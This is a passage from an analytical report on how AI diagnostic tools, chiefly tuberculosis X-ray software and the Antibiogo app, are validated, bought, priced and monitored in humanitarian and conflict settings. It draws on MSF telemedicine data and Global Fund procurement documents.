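These cases are a small and unusual selection. In 2016 field staff sought advice on only 0.02% of MSF's more than 10 million patients, while general practitioners in rich countries need a specialist for 5% to 8% of consultations. One hospital in the Central African Republic, which had no radiology expertise on site, sent 70% of the radiology cases. It sent none in January 2016, when insecurity halted its medical work. A validation study that relied on a hospital like this would stop receiving data just as conditions got worse.

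### How often outcomes come back

In October 2013 MSF's system began emailing each referrer 12 questions about the patient and the service, 21 days after a case arrived. *Quality Assurance of Teleconsultations in a Store-and-Forward Telemedicine Network* (Wootton, Liu and Bonnardot, 2014) reports the first nine months. *Experience with Quality Assurance in Two Store-and-Forward Telemedicine Networks* (Wootton, Liu and colleagues, 2015) compares MSF's system with a skin-disease service for general practitioners in New Zealand.

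| Network and period | Cases or requests | Reports returned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSF, nine months from October 2013 | 201 requests | 41 | 20% |
| MSF, August 2013 to July 2015 | 1,241 cases | 149 | 12% |
| New Zealand, August 2013 to July 2015 | 639 cases | 271 | 42% |
| MSF, 2013 to 2017 | 2,325 requests | 526 | 23% |

The MSF periods overlap. The 12% is lower partly because it is a share of all cases rather than of requests. The 526 reports in the last row cover only 9% of the 5,646 cases since 2010, though some of those cases predate the emails. Even in New Zealand, where family doctors stay in their posts and know their patients, most cases had no report.

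Based on the pilot's list of accounts by country, reporting seems to have been worst in some of the most disrupted places. Staff in South Sudan, Sudan, Syria and the Central African Republic together answered one of 44 requests, while those in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, also at war, answered nine of 32. Everywhere else, staff answered about a quarter. The numbers are small, and 12 of the 44 requests went to one account. Wootton and colleagues found no clear difference between referrers who replied and those who didn't, but they knew little about them because rotating staff share accounts. They suspect that staff turnover reduced replies, since the doctor who treated the patient has often left three weeks later.

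With so few reports, the benefit to patients is almost unknown. Delaigue and colleagues found that referrers noted a better outcome for the patient in 39% of cases. If that means 39% of the 526 reports, it is about 205 patients, and between 9% and 86% of patients across all 2,325 requests benefited, depending on what happened to the other 1,799. Wootton and colleagues suspect that referrers with good experiences were more likely to answer, which would make 39% too high for all patients.

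An AI programme would need far more follow-up reports than a telemedicine service. MSF's specialists handled a few dozen cases a week at their busiest, while the X-ray truck in Tondo screened up to 87 people a day. Staff who seldom report back on patients difficult enough to write up for a specialist are unlikely to do so more often for routine X-rays, particularly when no colleague is waiting for the answer. If the software wrongly cleared ten ill people and the programme asked about all of them three weeks later, it would hear about two or three at MSF's 23% reporting rate. The number would probably be lower, because people with a low score have no reason to come back until they are very ill.

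Wootton and colleagues proposed a shorter request that asked only about the patient. In 2017 the questionnaire still had 12 questions, and the response rate had barely changed since the pilot. Local doctors who stay for years may be better sources of information than visiting staff. MSF says its service sometimes keeps supporting health ministry teams after the charity has left a hospital.

### Whether the advice changed care

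Referrers who responded were enthusiastic about the advice, but they could not always follow it. In the pilot, 37 of the 39 who gave a definite answer found the advice helpful, but 15 of 41 could not follow it, mostly because the test or treatment was unavailable. In the longer comparison, 70% of MSF referrers could follow the advice, compared with 94% in New Zealand. An AI tool would fail in the same way if it recommended a CT scan to a hospital without a scanner, even if its diagnosis was accurate.

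The strongest evidence of an effect on patients comes from Somalia, where a distant team gave daily support to staff treating children. According to the review *Child public health interventions for conflict-affected populations*, the support was associated with significant changes to treatment in 64% of cases. In 25%, the remote team diagnosed a life-threatening condition that local staff had missed. The odds of an adverse outcome, defined as death or loss to follow-up, were 30% lower than in the previous year, and one fewer child had such an outcome for every 45 treated with remote support. These figures imply that the rate of adverse outcomes fell from about 8% to about 6%.

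The comparison with an earlier year can't separate the effect of the support from other changes, such as the season's epidemics or the supply of drugs. Counting lost patients as bad outcomes was better than ignoring them, but part of the gain could be that more families stayed until the end of treatment. Over time, the specialists also made fewer changes to the treatment of meningitis, chest infections and complicated malnutrition, probably because local staff were learning. In a programme that uses AI, a fall in disagreements could mean that staff were learning or that they had stopped checking.

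Between 2012 and 2015, volunteer doctors abroad supported Syrian intensive-care units that had lost their specialists, helping with about 90 patients a month. Parkes, Pillay and colleagues (2022) included this work in their review of 24 articles, *Telemedicine interventions in six conflict-affected countries in the WHO Eastern Mediterranean region*, and found that few programmes had built in any evaluation. Of the eight articles on Syria, three measured no outcomes and only one, on 19 children in intensive care, counted deaths.

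The evidence from radiology support in Syria is similar. *Radiology in conflict*, a review, describes a group of four volunteer radiologists and two trainees who began work in 2015, when one radiology trainee was serving 400,000 people. By January 2018 they had read 497 examinations, about 14 a month, and three-quarters of these were CT scans. Parkes and colleagues list the number of images as the only outcome the group measured. That count shows that scans can be read remotely during a war, but not how often the readings were right.

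### Specialist opinion as a reference standard

Where there is no laboratory, a specialist's reading may be the best available reference standard. Min used three radiologists this way for the children's X-rays, and telemedicine lets a hospital without a radiologist do the same. But specialists make mistakes too, and a study then counts some of the software's correct answers as errors.

Suppose a programme X-rays 1,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis. A remote radiologist finds 80 of them, about the share that the senior radiologist found in rural South Africa, and wrongly suspects tuberculosis in 90 of the other 900. The next table shows how two hypothetical products would perform.

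| | Measured against the radiologist | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software that is always right: sensitivity | 47% | 100% |
| Software that is always right: specificity | 98% | 100% |
| Software that copies the radiologist: sensitivity | 100% | 80% |
| Software that copies the radiologist: specificity | 100% | 90% |

The radiologist suspects 170 people, and the perfect software flags only the 80 of them who are ill. Measured against the radiologist's readings, the software's sensitivity therefore appears to be 80 ÷ 170, or about 47%. A buyer who relied on these results would choose the worse product.

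A programme can find out how far to trust its specialists by having two of them read the same images separately. The simple percentage on which they agree is misleading when disease is rare. If each flags 5% of X-rays at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them by luck, mostly because both call them clear. Statisticians therefore use kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

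kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

If the two readers agree on 95% of X-rays, kappa is only about 0.47, and each flags only half of the X-rays that the other considers suspicious. Software that found half of the first reader's suspicious X-rays, with as few false alarms as the second reader, would be doing as well as a second specialist. A study that reports only the software's agreement with one reader can't show this.

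Remote diagnoses also make a weaker reference standard when the images lose detail or a few specialists do most of the reading. *Teleradiology Usage and User Satisfaction with the Telemedicine System* covers 564 cases that MSF staff sent between 2010 and 2014. About 97% of the files were JPEGs, which can lack detail that software would have if it read the original images. Four of the 14 radiologists reported 90% of the cases, so their habits would have dominated any reference standard built from those reports.

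Written cases depend on what the referrer chose to include. In *A Retrospective Analysis of Pediatric Cases Handled by the MSF Tele-Expertise System*, an experienced MSF paediatrician reviewed 48 randomly chosen cases and gave the referrers' information an average score of 2.8 out of 5 and the appropriateness of the replies 3.3. The paediatrician thought somewhat more than two-thirds of the replies were useful to the patient, a less favourable assessment than the referrers' own.

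Researchers could also use archives like MSF's to test language models, by giving the models the stored cases and comparing their answers with the specialists' replies. Hart (2026), describing a programme in which more than 100 US doctors advise about 1,350 African clinicians, notes that few such comparisons exist. They would measure agreement, but where the model and the specialist differed, researchers could seldom tell from the archive which was right, because MSF has outcome reports for so few of its cases.

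### Checking a sample of results

Specialists can also check a running service by rereading a random sample of its work. From 2013, MSF's system picked one past case a month, and a panel of coordinators scored its handling and its value to the patient, the referrer and MSF. The median score for the 50 cases reviewed by mid-2017 was 8 out of 10. MSF plotted the scores on a control chart, which shows how much results normally vary by chance, so that it could investigate unusual ones.

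One case, in May 2015, fell outside the limits. Two coordinators had assigned it at the same moment, and an infectious-disease opinion then took more than a week. MSF changed the software to make this less likely. The reviewers were busy, and in the first two years they completed 123 of 345 requested assessments (36%). They also ran the service they were scoring. Without knowing patients' outcomes, they could judge whether advice was sensible but rarely whether it was correct.

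Fifty cases are too few to find uncommon errors. If one consultation in 100 contained a serious mistake, a random sample of 50 would have a 39% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance. To check 300 cases for tuberculosis software, a distant radiologist would reread about six X-rays a week for a year, chosen at random from those the software had cleared. That work is manageable, since MSF's service was already handling a median of 18 radiology cases a week by 2017. The radiologist would still miss people whose tuberculosis doesn't show on an X-ray, so these checks can't replace sputum tests on a sample of people the software scored low.

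The International Organization for Migration (IOM) has much greater capacity. Its teleradiology centre in Nairobi opened in 2016 and receives digital X-rays from more than 55 centres that examine refugees and migrants in sub-Saharan Africa. According to IOM, its radiologists there had screened more than a million chest X-rays for tuberculosis by December 2023. IOM's account doesn't include how many cases they found or how often two readers disagreed.

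IOM is now adding software. With the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the company Qure.ai, it plans to screen more than 250,000 migrants and refugees in Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, in health facilities that IOM and national authorities run. UNRIC's *IOM and Novo Nordisk* says that IOM radiologists will review and validate the results, and that IOM may extend the model to other countries if it succeeds. The partners don't appear to have published any results yet.

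The announcement leaves open how the radiologists will check. If they read every X-ray without seeing the score, IOM could compare the software with its readers in each country and on each type of machine, on a scale that few studies have matched. If they see the score first, automation bias may make the software look better than it is. If they read only the flagged X-rays, verification will be partial. Sputum results for everyone flagged by either the radiologists or the software would help show which was right when they disagreed.

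Reading every image also takes nearly as much radiologist time as working without software. One of IOM's aims is to cut costs, so it will be tempted to check fewer images once the early results look good. Continuing to read a random share of the cleared X-rays would keep much of the saving and still reveal a drop in accuracy at a new site.

### Antibiogo and its remote checks

Antibiogo, MSF's app for reading antibiotic susceptibility tests, began as an attempt to replace remote checking. MSF opened a laboratory in Aden, Yemen, in 2016 but couldn't find enough microbiologists to interpret its results. Nada Malou, an MSF microbiologist in France, interpreted about 300 results a month from Aden and a laboratory in Mali, according to AMR Insights' *Treating antibiotic resistance* (2021). MSF Foundation's *Antibiogo* explains that remote interpretation worked but was too slow for some patients.

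The app classifies each bacterium as susceptible, resistant or in between for each antibiotic. Agreement below means that the app and the reference gave the same category. *AI-based mobile application to fight antibiotic resistance* (Pascucci, Royer and colleagues, 2021) tested the app's automatic readings without human correction. *Antibiogo as an innovative solution to detect antimicrobial resistance* (Rapoud, Cramer and colleagues) tested the app in 2022 on patients' samples in Jordan, Mali and Senegal. The independent evaluation supported by ICARS took place at the laboratory of EUCAST, the committee that sets European standards for these tests.

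| Evaluation | Reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pascucci and colleagues, about 645 plates from a French hospital | The hospital's automatic reader | 90% |
| Pascucci and colleagues, eight plates prepared in Amman | Eight technicians with rulers | 98% |
| Rapoud and colleagues, 378 bacterial samples | Expert microbiologist | 88.8% |
| EUCAST laboratory, app's first reading | Manual measurement | 69.6% |
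| EUCAST laboratory, after a technician's corrections | Manual measurement | 96.4% |

The most dangerous mistake is to call a resistant bacterium susceptible, because the patient then gets a drug that won't work. In their conference slides, Rapoud and colleagues report five such errors among 1,988 resistant results (0.25%), well under the 3% that the international standard allows. Most disagreements involved the middle category, which often means that the drug works at a higher dose. The app's agreement was lowest for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, at 67%. Two-thirds of the *Pseudomonas* samples came from MSF's hospital in Amman, which operates on people injured in the region's wars.

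This evaluation tested the app's interpretation more than its measurements. The microbiologist worked from the app's photographs and ring measurements without seeing its conclusions, so a wrongly measured ring could lead both to the wrong conclusion. The EUCAST laboratory avoided this problem by measuring the rings by hand. It found that the app's first reading led to the wrong category in about three cases out of ten, and that a trained technician corrected most of these errors. When the measurements were right, the app's interpretation matched an expert's 99.1% of the time, according to ICARS.

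The safety of the app therefore depends largely on the technician. A technician who accepted every proposed ring, out of haste or misplaced trust, might get results closer to 70% than to 96%. With corrections, reading a plate in the app took about three minutes, roughly twice as long as an experienced technician needs without it. When MSF introduced Antibiogo, it trained staff for five days, with two hours on the app and the rest on good laboratory practice. Staff in Yemen were reluctant at first because they feared a black box.

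More than 120 laboratories in 22 countries and territories, including Gaza, Yemen and Afghanistan, have received the training. An MSF laboratory in Bangui, Central African Republic, used the app for blood tests during an outbreak of resistant *Klebsiella* in a neonatal unit, according to *Extended spectrum beta-lactamase Klebsiella pneumoniae (ESBL-KP) bloodstream infection outbreak*.

Experts can still check readings remotely, because the app stores the photographs and a technician can send a report to an outside microbiologist for approval. In Malou's day an expert saw every result. Now experts see only the results sent to them, and neither MSF nor ICARS reports how many are sent or how often the expert changes the reading. A microbiologist who reviewed a random sample of stored photographs each month could count the errors, including those that technicians missed.

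A photograph doesn't reveal every fault, such as a technician spreading too many bacteria on the plate. To catch these faults, laboratories test reference strains, bacteria whose correct results are known. The three laboratories in the 2022 evaluation did so every week, both by hand and with the app. This check doesn't require a remote expert or follow-up on the patient. The closest equivalent for tuberculosis software is a fixed set of X-rays with known diagnoses, which would reveal a change in the software but not a fault in the local X-ray machine.

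## How do donors and procurement affect which software is used and how it is checked?

Donors and purchasing agencies narrow the choice of software through their product lists and price agreements, though they seldom order a clinic to use a particular product. In early 2025 the Global Fund's product list and the main central purchasing catalogue contained the same three CAD products. Buyers ask makers for regulatory approval, and more recently for WHO's approval, but not for proof that the software is accurate where staff will use it. A programme that wants to measure that accuracy usually has to find the money itself, while its main donors are cutting their grants.

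### From the grant to the clinic

AI reads X-rays in over 22 countries where the Global Fund pays for tuberculosis programmes, according to *A New Front Line* (Sands, 2026). The money goes to a principal recipient, which may be the health ministry, a UN agency or an aid organisation. The recipient chooses a product that meets the Fund's quality policy, buys it through its own tender or a central purchasing service, and distributes it to hospitals and mobile teams.

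In Turkmenistan, a stable country, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used Global Fund support to equip the central and regional tuberculosis hospitals with portable X-ray units and CAD4TB. UNDP (2025) cites WHO's recommendation, describes the software as highly accurate and reports that it trained medical staff. It doesn't mention a local accuracy study or a threshold, though a press release might omit these.

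Private foundations sometimes bypass the usual steps. For example, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's partnership with IOM in East Africa included the choice of software.

Sands argues that countries are best placed to decide how to use the Global Fund's money. A ministry can decide whether to spend it on X-rays, but it has less choice of software. The Fund's *List of eligible X-rays systems and CAD/AI software for TB Screening* (2025) contains CAD4TB, qXR and the Chinese company Infervision's InferRead DR Chest. Recipients may buy other products that meet the Fund's policy, and DeepTek, an Indian company, told Scoop that its software complies. But a small aid organisation is unlikely to gather the evidence for an unlisted product when three others are ready to order.

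A buyer who chooses an X-ray machine for its price or weight may also be choosing the CAD software. By 2024, 13 X-ray models offered CAD as an optional package, according to the Global Fund (2024). Most machines on the Fund's list work with several CAD products, but the Fund lists an Indian mobile unit and a South African portable one only with qXR, and two Chinese portable units only with InferRead.

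"Compatible" on such a list means only that the software can open the machine's images. The comparison of machines in South Africa and Lesotho suggested that the same threshold doesn't work on every machine.

### What suppliers have to prove

The Fund's list gives every product the same eligibility criterion, "GHTF", which means that the product has market approval under the system of a member of the former Global Harmonization Task Force (the United States, Canada, the European Union, Japan or Australia). The same criterion applies to an X-ray generator and to a program that decides who gets a sputum test. The list dates from March 2025, about three months before WHO approved six CAD products, so newer purchases can rely on stronger evidence. WHO prequalification may eventually add a check on how makers manage updates.

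The Stop TB Partnership's Global Drug Facility buys tuberculosis drugs and equipment on behalf of countries, and it is now choosing software suppliers again. According to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026), makers first submit a file showing that they meet the facility's quality and technical requirements. Those that pass can bid in a closed tender, and the winners may get a long-term agreement and a place in the catalogue. Applications close on 31 December 2026.

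Neither the Fund's list nor the facility's January 2025 catalogue gives a version number for the software. WHO approvals and accuracy studies apply to a particular version, but buyers order by brand name. A ministry that orders "CAD4TB" therefore has to ask the supplier whether it will receive the version that WHO assessed.

### Prices and licences

Suppliers have charged for CAD per scan, per year, per three-year period or once for a perpetual licence. The table shows the Stop TB Partnership's catalogue prices for January 2025. The software prices are assumed to be in US dollars, like those of most of the catalogue's X-ray kits.

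| | CAD4TB | qXR | InferRead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual licence | 8,975 | 11,000 | 9,800 |
| Three-year licence with support | 8,552 | 16,000 | 7,100 |
| Box or laptop to run it | 2,750 | 3,000 | 2,300 |
| Installation and training | 1,064 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Support extension, three years | 9,500 | 8,000 | 3,600 |
| First purchase with three-year licence | 12,366 | 21,500 | 10,400 |

The last row adds the licence, the computer, and installation and training, all of which the buyer must order. These licences allow unlimited scans and offline use, which matters in a camp without reliable internet. Extending the support is optional. For CAD4TB, a three-year extension costs more than the perpetual licence, so a programme can own the software and still be unable to afford continued support.

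Central purchasing hasn't lowered every price. When the facility first listed CAD, the Stop TB Partnership (2021) offered InferRead for $5,000 and CAD4TB for $16,700, each with a perpetual licence, hardware, installation, training and a year of support. By January 2025, the licence, hardware, installation and training cost about $13,100 for InferRead, more than double the 2021 package price, and about $12,800 for CAD4TB, almost a quarter less.

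The latest price cut came in July 2026 from Unitaid, a health agency hosted by WHO, and the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI). Their agreements with DeepTek and with Delft Imaging, which makes CAD4TB, set the price at $2,500 to $2,850 a year for each X-ray unit, or $7,500 for three years. CHAI (2026) gives the previous price as $7,000 to $12,000 a year and the saving as up to 65%. The fee covers unlimited scans, installation, training, updates and maintenance. Public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries are eligible for this price.

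The saving is smaller for anyone who could already buy from the catalogue. Three years of CAD4TB with installation and training cost $9,616 there in January 2025, so the new price is about 22% lower. The saving may be smaller still if the buyer has to supply the computer, which isn't among the items CHAI lists.

A yearly fee suits busy programmes better than small ones. At the $0.70 per scan assumed in the Stop TB Partnership's 2021 comparison, a $2,500 yearly fee saves money only above about 3,600 X-rays a year. The Kakuma refugee camp took roughly 4,100 a year, so it would save a little. The Ethiopian programme X-rayed 593 displaced people in 15 months, which would have cost about $415 at the per-scan price.

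But a price per scan also makes checking more expensive. A programme that reruns 1,000 stored X-rays to see how an update has changed the scores would pay $700, compared with nothing extra under an unlimited licence.

### Who pays for checking accuracy

The catalogue has prices for software, training, spare power banks and radiation badges, but none for a local accuracy study. WHO's recommended design would need about $90,000 of Xpert tests in a population where 2% of people have tuberculosis. That is more than seven times the price of the CAD4TB package, and more than the combined price of the package and a $56,560 portable X-ray kit from the same company.

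The Global Fund's *Tuberculosis Information Note* (2025) advises countries on what to request in the next round of grants. Its priorities include X-ray screening with or without CAD, molecular tests as the first test for tuberculosis, and quality assurance for laboratories. It does not list quality assurance for CAD software, which determines whose sputum reaches the laboratory. A country could probably request money for this under "quality improvement", but it would have to come up with the idea itself.

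Chen and colleagues note that WHO's recommendation includes local threshold calibration and ongoing monitoring, but that programmes often have no budget for either. Some sites also lack the data and resources to set their own threshold, according to the 2023 review *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays*. Without clear guidance, the first programmes to use CAD chose their thresholds in ways that *Early user perspectives* describes as "diverse and unstructured".

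Donors are more willing to pay for confirmatory tests. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation and the Global Fund are backing nearly three million rapid molecular tests for 13 countries, according to the Aurum Institute's *Bringing Rapid TB Diagnosis Closer to Communities* (2026). The tests give a result in under an hour and work in small clinics, but WHO recommends them only for detecting tuberculosis, not rifampicin resistance. That averages about 230,000 tests per country. Testing 300 randomly chosen people with low software scores would use about 0.1% of that supply, so countries that receive the tests could spare enough for a small check on missed cases.

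Public money pays for most of the independent comparisons between products. The Stop TB Partnership holds 30,957 chest X-rays from four screening projects that it funded between 2015 and 2020, and it keeps them private so that companies can't train their software on them. Canada's foreign ministry paid for the projects and the analyses. Companies can ask for an evaluation, so one that expects a poor result can choose not to. The partnership surveyed 27 developers that had a CAD product or would soon have one, and 11 completed the survey.

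The partnership also promotes the technology it evaluates. It sells CAD through the Global Drug Facility, and one of its projects introduced the software in seven countries. Onno, Ahmad Khan and Daftary (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-based computer aided detection (AI-CAD) in the fight against tuberculosis*, write that many partnerships have produced benchmarks and comparisons that help products gain "market access". Onno and David (2024), in *Détecter la tuberculose par algorithmes*, write that advocates have promoted CAD as an easy solution to a complex problem.

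This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that the results are biased. The partnership has published unflattering results, including an evaluation in which only one of 11 products met WHO's older accuracy target. The bigger effect is probably on which questions researchers ask. Comparing products on stored images helps a buyer choose between them, but it doesn't show whether any of them works in a particular camp, or whether the programme would find more patients by spending the money on nurses and sputum tests.

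### What grants and contracts reward

Suppliers advertise how many people their products have screened. CHAI's announcement includes Delft Imaging's figure of 55 million people in more than 90 countries, which is evidence that the company can deliver but not that the results were accurate. Donors used to have similar reasons to count X-rays, but the Global Fund has become more selective. *The TB Quarterly Update* (Global Fund, 2026) gives low priority to mass chest X-ray camps for the general population, especially those that have found fewer cases than expected.

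The Fund goes further in its information note, telling countries to stop active case finding, in which teams go out to look for patients, if the screening yield is below the estimated prevalence in the population. The rule pushes teams towards people at higher risk, as the Fund intends. But yield can fall below prevalence even in a good programme, because no screening method finds every case.

Suppose 1% of the people in a camp have tuberculosis, the software flags 80% of them, and Xpert confirms 85% of the cases it flags. The yield is 0.68%. The team has found about two-thirds of the cases, but under the rule it should stop. To pass, it would have to screen a group in which tuberculosis is about one and a half times as common as in the whole camp. If the camp is only a few months old, the prevalence estimate may also be a guess, and the team could fail because that estimate is too high.

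The rule gives managers no reason to find out which cases the software misses. Testing 300 low scorers would cost $3,900. If 1% of them have tuberculosis, the tests would find about three cases, at $1,300 each. In Tondo, at a threshold of 28, tests cost an average of about $85 per case found. A manager who reports the cost per case would therefore make the programme look worse by checking the software, unless the donor accepts the check as a separate expense.

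Suppliers also influence the threshold. According to the catalogue, CAD4TB and qXR both use a pre-set threshold to turn the score into a positive or negative result. A programme that never changes this setting uses the maker's threshold, often without having decided to. In Tondo, the threshold that CAD4TB's maker recommends would have missed more than a quarter of the cases the software found at a threshold of 28.

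Contracts with updates included also commit buyers to software that doesn't exist yet. CAD4TB's maker releases a new version about once a year, so a programme with a three-year licence could use two or three versions that nobody had evaluated when it signed. In a comparison on 12,890 X-rays, the Stop TB Partnership found that a new version can differ enough from the old one to resemble a different product. An older, unsupported perpetual licence at least keeps the scores on the same scale. Buyers need the right to refuse or delay an update, which the July 2026 announcement doesn't mention.

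### Control of the images

Chest X-rays with confirmed sputum results are valuable to companies as training data for their software. Images from displaced or malnourished people would be especially useful, since hardly any studies include these groups. A company could train on them to make its product more accurate for these groups, but nobody could then use the same images for a fair test of that product.

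Neither the catalogue's software pages nor the July 2026 announcement mentions who may keep or reuse the images, so the supplier's contract must specify this. A hospital can keep its images on site by running the software offline on a local box, but it still needs to know whether an engineer may copy them during maintenance and who deletes them when the programme closes.

Patients have little say in this. In *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, Vinck and Pham (2026) point out that people in crises often hand over information because they need a service, and can't foresee its later commercial uses. Removing names doesn't solve the problem, since someone may be able to identify people by combining datasets. The paper covers humanitarian AI in general, and much of it is about language models that analyse interviews, but someone who needs an X-ray to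 find out why they are coughing blood is in the same position. In *Strengthening the TB response with artificial intelligence and the right to health*, Citro, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) also list privacy and the cost of keeping the tools running among the risks of AI for people with tuberculosis.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

The United States, long the largest single-country donor to tuberculosis programmes, froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025 and closed its aid agency, USAID, that July. USAID had also funded guidance on CAD, including part of the Stop TB Partnership's 2021 manual for programmes. The Global Fund then raised less than it had hoped, and in an information note it tells most countries to expect smaller grants, with the deepest cuts for richer countries that have less disease.

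WHO estimates that 10.6 million people worldwide fell ill with tuberculosis in 2025 and 1.1 million died, both fewer than the year before, according to the Xinhua report *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降* (Wang, 2026). WHO's *Amid challenges, countries increase domestic investment to protect progress against tuberculosis* (2026) attributes part of this improvement to governments spending more of their own money.

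But 30 countries account for 88% of new cases, so a small country at war could lose most of its testing with little effect on the total. The figures are also estimates that depend partly on the cases countries report. A clinic that runs out of tests reports fewer cases, which can look like progress.

Quarterly figures can show a disruption that yearly totals hide. In Zambia, a stable country, a USAID project helped introduce stool tests for children who can't cough up sputum. According to the Global Fund's quarterly update, clinics collected 3,410 samples from children under five in the last quarter of 2024, 2,659 in the first quarter of 2025 and 2,122 in the second, which was 30% lower than a year earlier. The number recovered to 3,054 by the end of 2025. The timing fits the aid freeze, but the update doesn't explain the fall, and other causes are possible. Lesotho, another stable country,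 reported 5% more tuberculosis cases in 2025 than in 2024.

No such series seems to be public for a crisis setting. The Ethiopian programme that tested few of the displaced people it flagged ran during the same months as the cuts. MSH doesn't explain why so few were tested, so the low number can't be attributed to the cuts.

The broad effects on X-ray programmes are clearer. CHAI reports that many programmes bought access licences that have since expired, and their governments can't afford the renewal or warranty prices. It doesn't say how many programmes are affected or name the countries. The Global Fund also wants governments to take over licence fees, equipment warranties and server maintenance, ideally before the next round of grants ends. This might make a programme more secure in a stable country, but where the health ministry can't pay its nurses, these costs would probably go unpaid.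 The Fund may make exceptions, because it has a separate policy for "challenging operating environments" in which it suggests a mix of humanitarian aid and longer-term investment.

### When licences, tests or supervision lapse

Software, machines and laboratories fail in different ways when funding stops. Hardly any programme has described its own experience, so the table shows what would probably happen, based on how the licences and equipment work.

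| What lapses | What happens next | How soon staff would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year or yearly licence | The software stops giving scores | At once |
| Support for a perpetual licence | The old version runs until the computer fails | Perhaps not for years |
| X-ray warranty | The first major fault ends screening | At the first fault |
| Xpert cartridges | Scores continue but nobody confirms them | At once |
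| Supervision and accuracy checks | Everything appears to work | Perhaps never |

An expired software licence is disruptive but fairly safe, because staff know they have no score and can go back to asking about symptoms. They may stop taking X-rays if the X-ray unit came with the software and no radiologist works nearby. Replacing a broken X-ray unit can cause a less obvious problem if the donor supplies a different model, because the old score threshold may not suit the new machine.

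Losing supervision is harder to notice. To save money, the Global Fund suggests replacing monthly supervision visits with quarterly ones and online check-ins where possible. A mobile team like the one in Tondo, which screened up to 87 people a day about three times a week, could see 3,400 people between quarterly visits, up from about 1,100 between monthly ones. If an update changed the scores just after a visit, the software could wrongly clear patients for three months. The online check-ins could prevent this if the supervisor asked for the software version and referral rate each time, since a sudden change in either would be a warning.

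At the prices CHAI quotes, the July 2026 agreements cut the yearly software cost for each X-ray unit by between $4,500 and $9,150, enough to buy about 350 to 700 Xpert tests at $13 each. But a programme that X-rays 10,000 people and refers a third of them needs about $43,000 of Xpert tests, compared with a licence fee of under $3,000. Cheaper software therefore makes it easier to start a screening programme, but not much easier to keep it running.

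### The case for buying centrally

Central buyers can compare 27 developers, negotiate with them and judge their technical files, which a hospital in a war zone can't sensibly do. Delft Imaging's portable X-ray kit cost $66,750 when the facility first listed it in 2021 and $56,560 in January 2025. By then the catalogue also had a kit from another maker for $21,505. Unitaid and CHAI negotiated a lower price for another portable unit in 2025.

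Central buying also sets a minimum standard. Without the lists, a programme might accept whichever product a company offered free, even one that had failed WHO's assessment. The facility makes training a compulsory part of the order, which a hospital short of money might otherwise skip. Ordering from a catalogue with agreed prices should be faster than writing a tender, and speed matters in a camp where people may move on within months. However, the Global Fund reminds recipients that its list doesn't replace the procurement procedures that national law requires.

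The disadvantage is that a weakness in one product affects every programme that buys it. If all three catalogue products missed tuberculosis in malnourished adults, buyers in dozens of countries would miss these cases, and none would have a better product for comparison. But many sites using the same few products could pool their results and detect such a weakness sooner than a single hospital could, if they recorded software versions and thresholds and tested some patients with low scores.

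Central buyers have enough influence to ask suppliers for better terms. Unitaid and CHAI persuaded two suppliers to include updates and training, and to promise free access to future versions for children. They could also have asked for notice before each update, the right to stay on an old version, scores and images in a form that an outside checker can use, and a ban on using patients' images to train software unless the programme agrees. The Global Drug Facility could write such terms into the tender that follows its current selection of suppliers.

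Better contracts would not settle who makes the decisions. Vinck and Pham argue that local validation exercises are not enough if outsiders still choose the model, control procurement and set the acceptable level of risk. For tuberculosis software, the threshold sets that level of risk, because it determines how many ill people a programme will miss to save tests. A clinic can't act on the software errors it measures if it can't change the threshold, delay an update or order more cartridges.

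## Should software be used in a crisis before it has been validated there?

Software should sometimes be used in a crisis before it has been validated there. This is easiest to defend when the software has passed an independent evaluation elsewhere, nobody on site can read an X-ray, and a high score leads only to a sputum test. It is hardest to defend when patients with low scores miss a test they would otherwise have had, or when a high score alone starts treatment. WHO's ethical framework for emergencies doesn't settle the question, because WHO wrote it mainly for unproven drugs and has so far left out diagnostic tools.

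### The case for starting early

War can leave a hospital with nobody to read an X-ray. Alkhalil, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *AI in conflict zones*, report that Syria went from 0.529 doctors per 1,000 people in 2010 to 0.291 in 2018, and that shortages were even worse in specialties such as radiology and intensive care.

In a crisis, even badly adjusted software may be much better than none. At a threshold of 40, CAD4TB version 7 would have missed a third of the confirmed tuberculosis cases in rural South Africa, but testing the same number of people chosen at random would have missed about nine in ten. Asking about symptoms is a more serious alternative, but in north-east Nigeria it took more than twice as many tests as the software to find about as many cases. The software therefore helps most where tests are scarce.

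A false alarm also does little harm if the score only decides who gives sputum, because the person loses some time and the programme uses up a $13 test.

Waiting for validation can also harm patients. In the earlier example of a camp where 1% of people are ill, a team that screened 10,000 people with the software in a year would find 68 cases. If it relied on symptom questions instead, and these led to a test for only half of the ill, it would find about 43. A programme that waited a year for the money and approval to do a local study would leave about 25 more people undiagnosed. Tuberculosis kills about half of people who are never treated, though some of the 25 would come back sicker and be diagnosed then.

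The aid cuts have strengthened this argument. Michele Barry, Gary Darmstadt and Jamie Hansen discussed AI in humanitarian work in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2025. Barry said that creative uses of AI could save lives now that the United States has withdrawn funding, according to the Stanford Center for Innovation in Global Health (2025). But she also called for attention to the cost of these tools and the ethics of testing them in humanitarian settings, and Darmstadt warned of misuse among people about whom there is little data.

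The need to avoid delay justifies using software before the local results are in, but it doesn't justify skipping validation. A team can test a random sample of low scorers while it screens people, so validation need not delay screening.

### The case against

The people most at risk are those the software wrongly clears, and most programmes never count them. Some may end up worse off than if nobody had screened them, because a clear X-ray result gives them a reason to ignore a cough. In a rich country they might see another doctor, but a camp may have no other doctor and nobody to complain to.

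Screening can also take tests from patients who need them more. Of the patients who come to a clinic with symptoms, 10–20% typically have tuberculosis, so 30 tests should find roughly three to six cases. If the programme used those 30 tests on people flagged in a population where 0.5% are ill, it would probably find one case or none.

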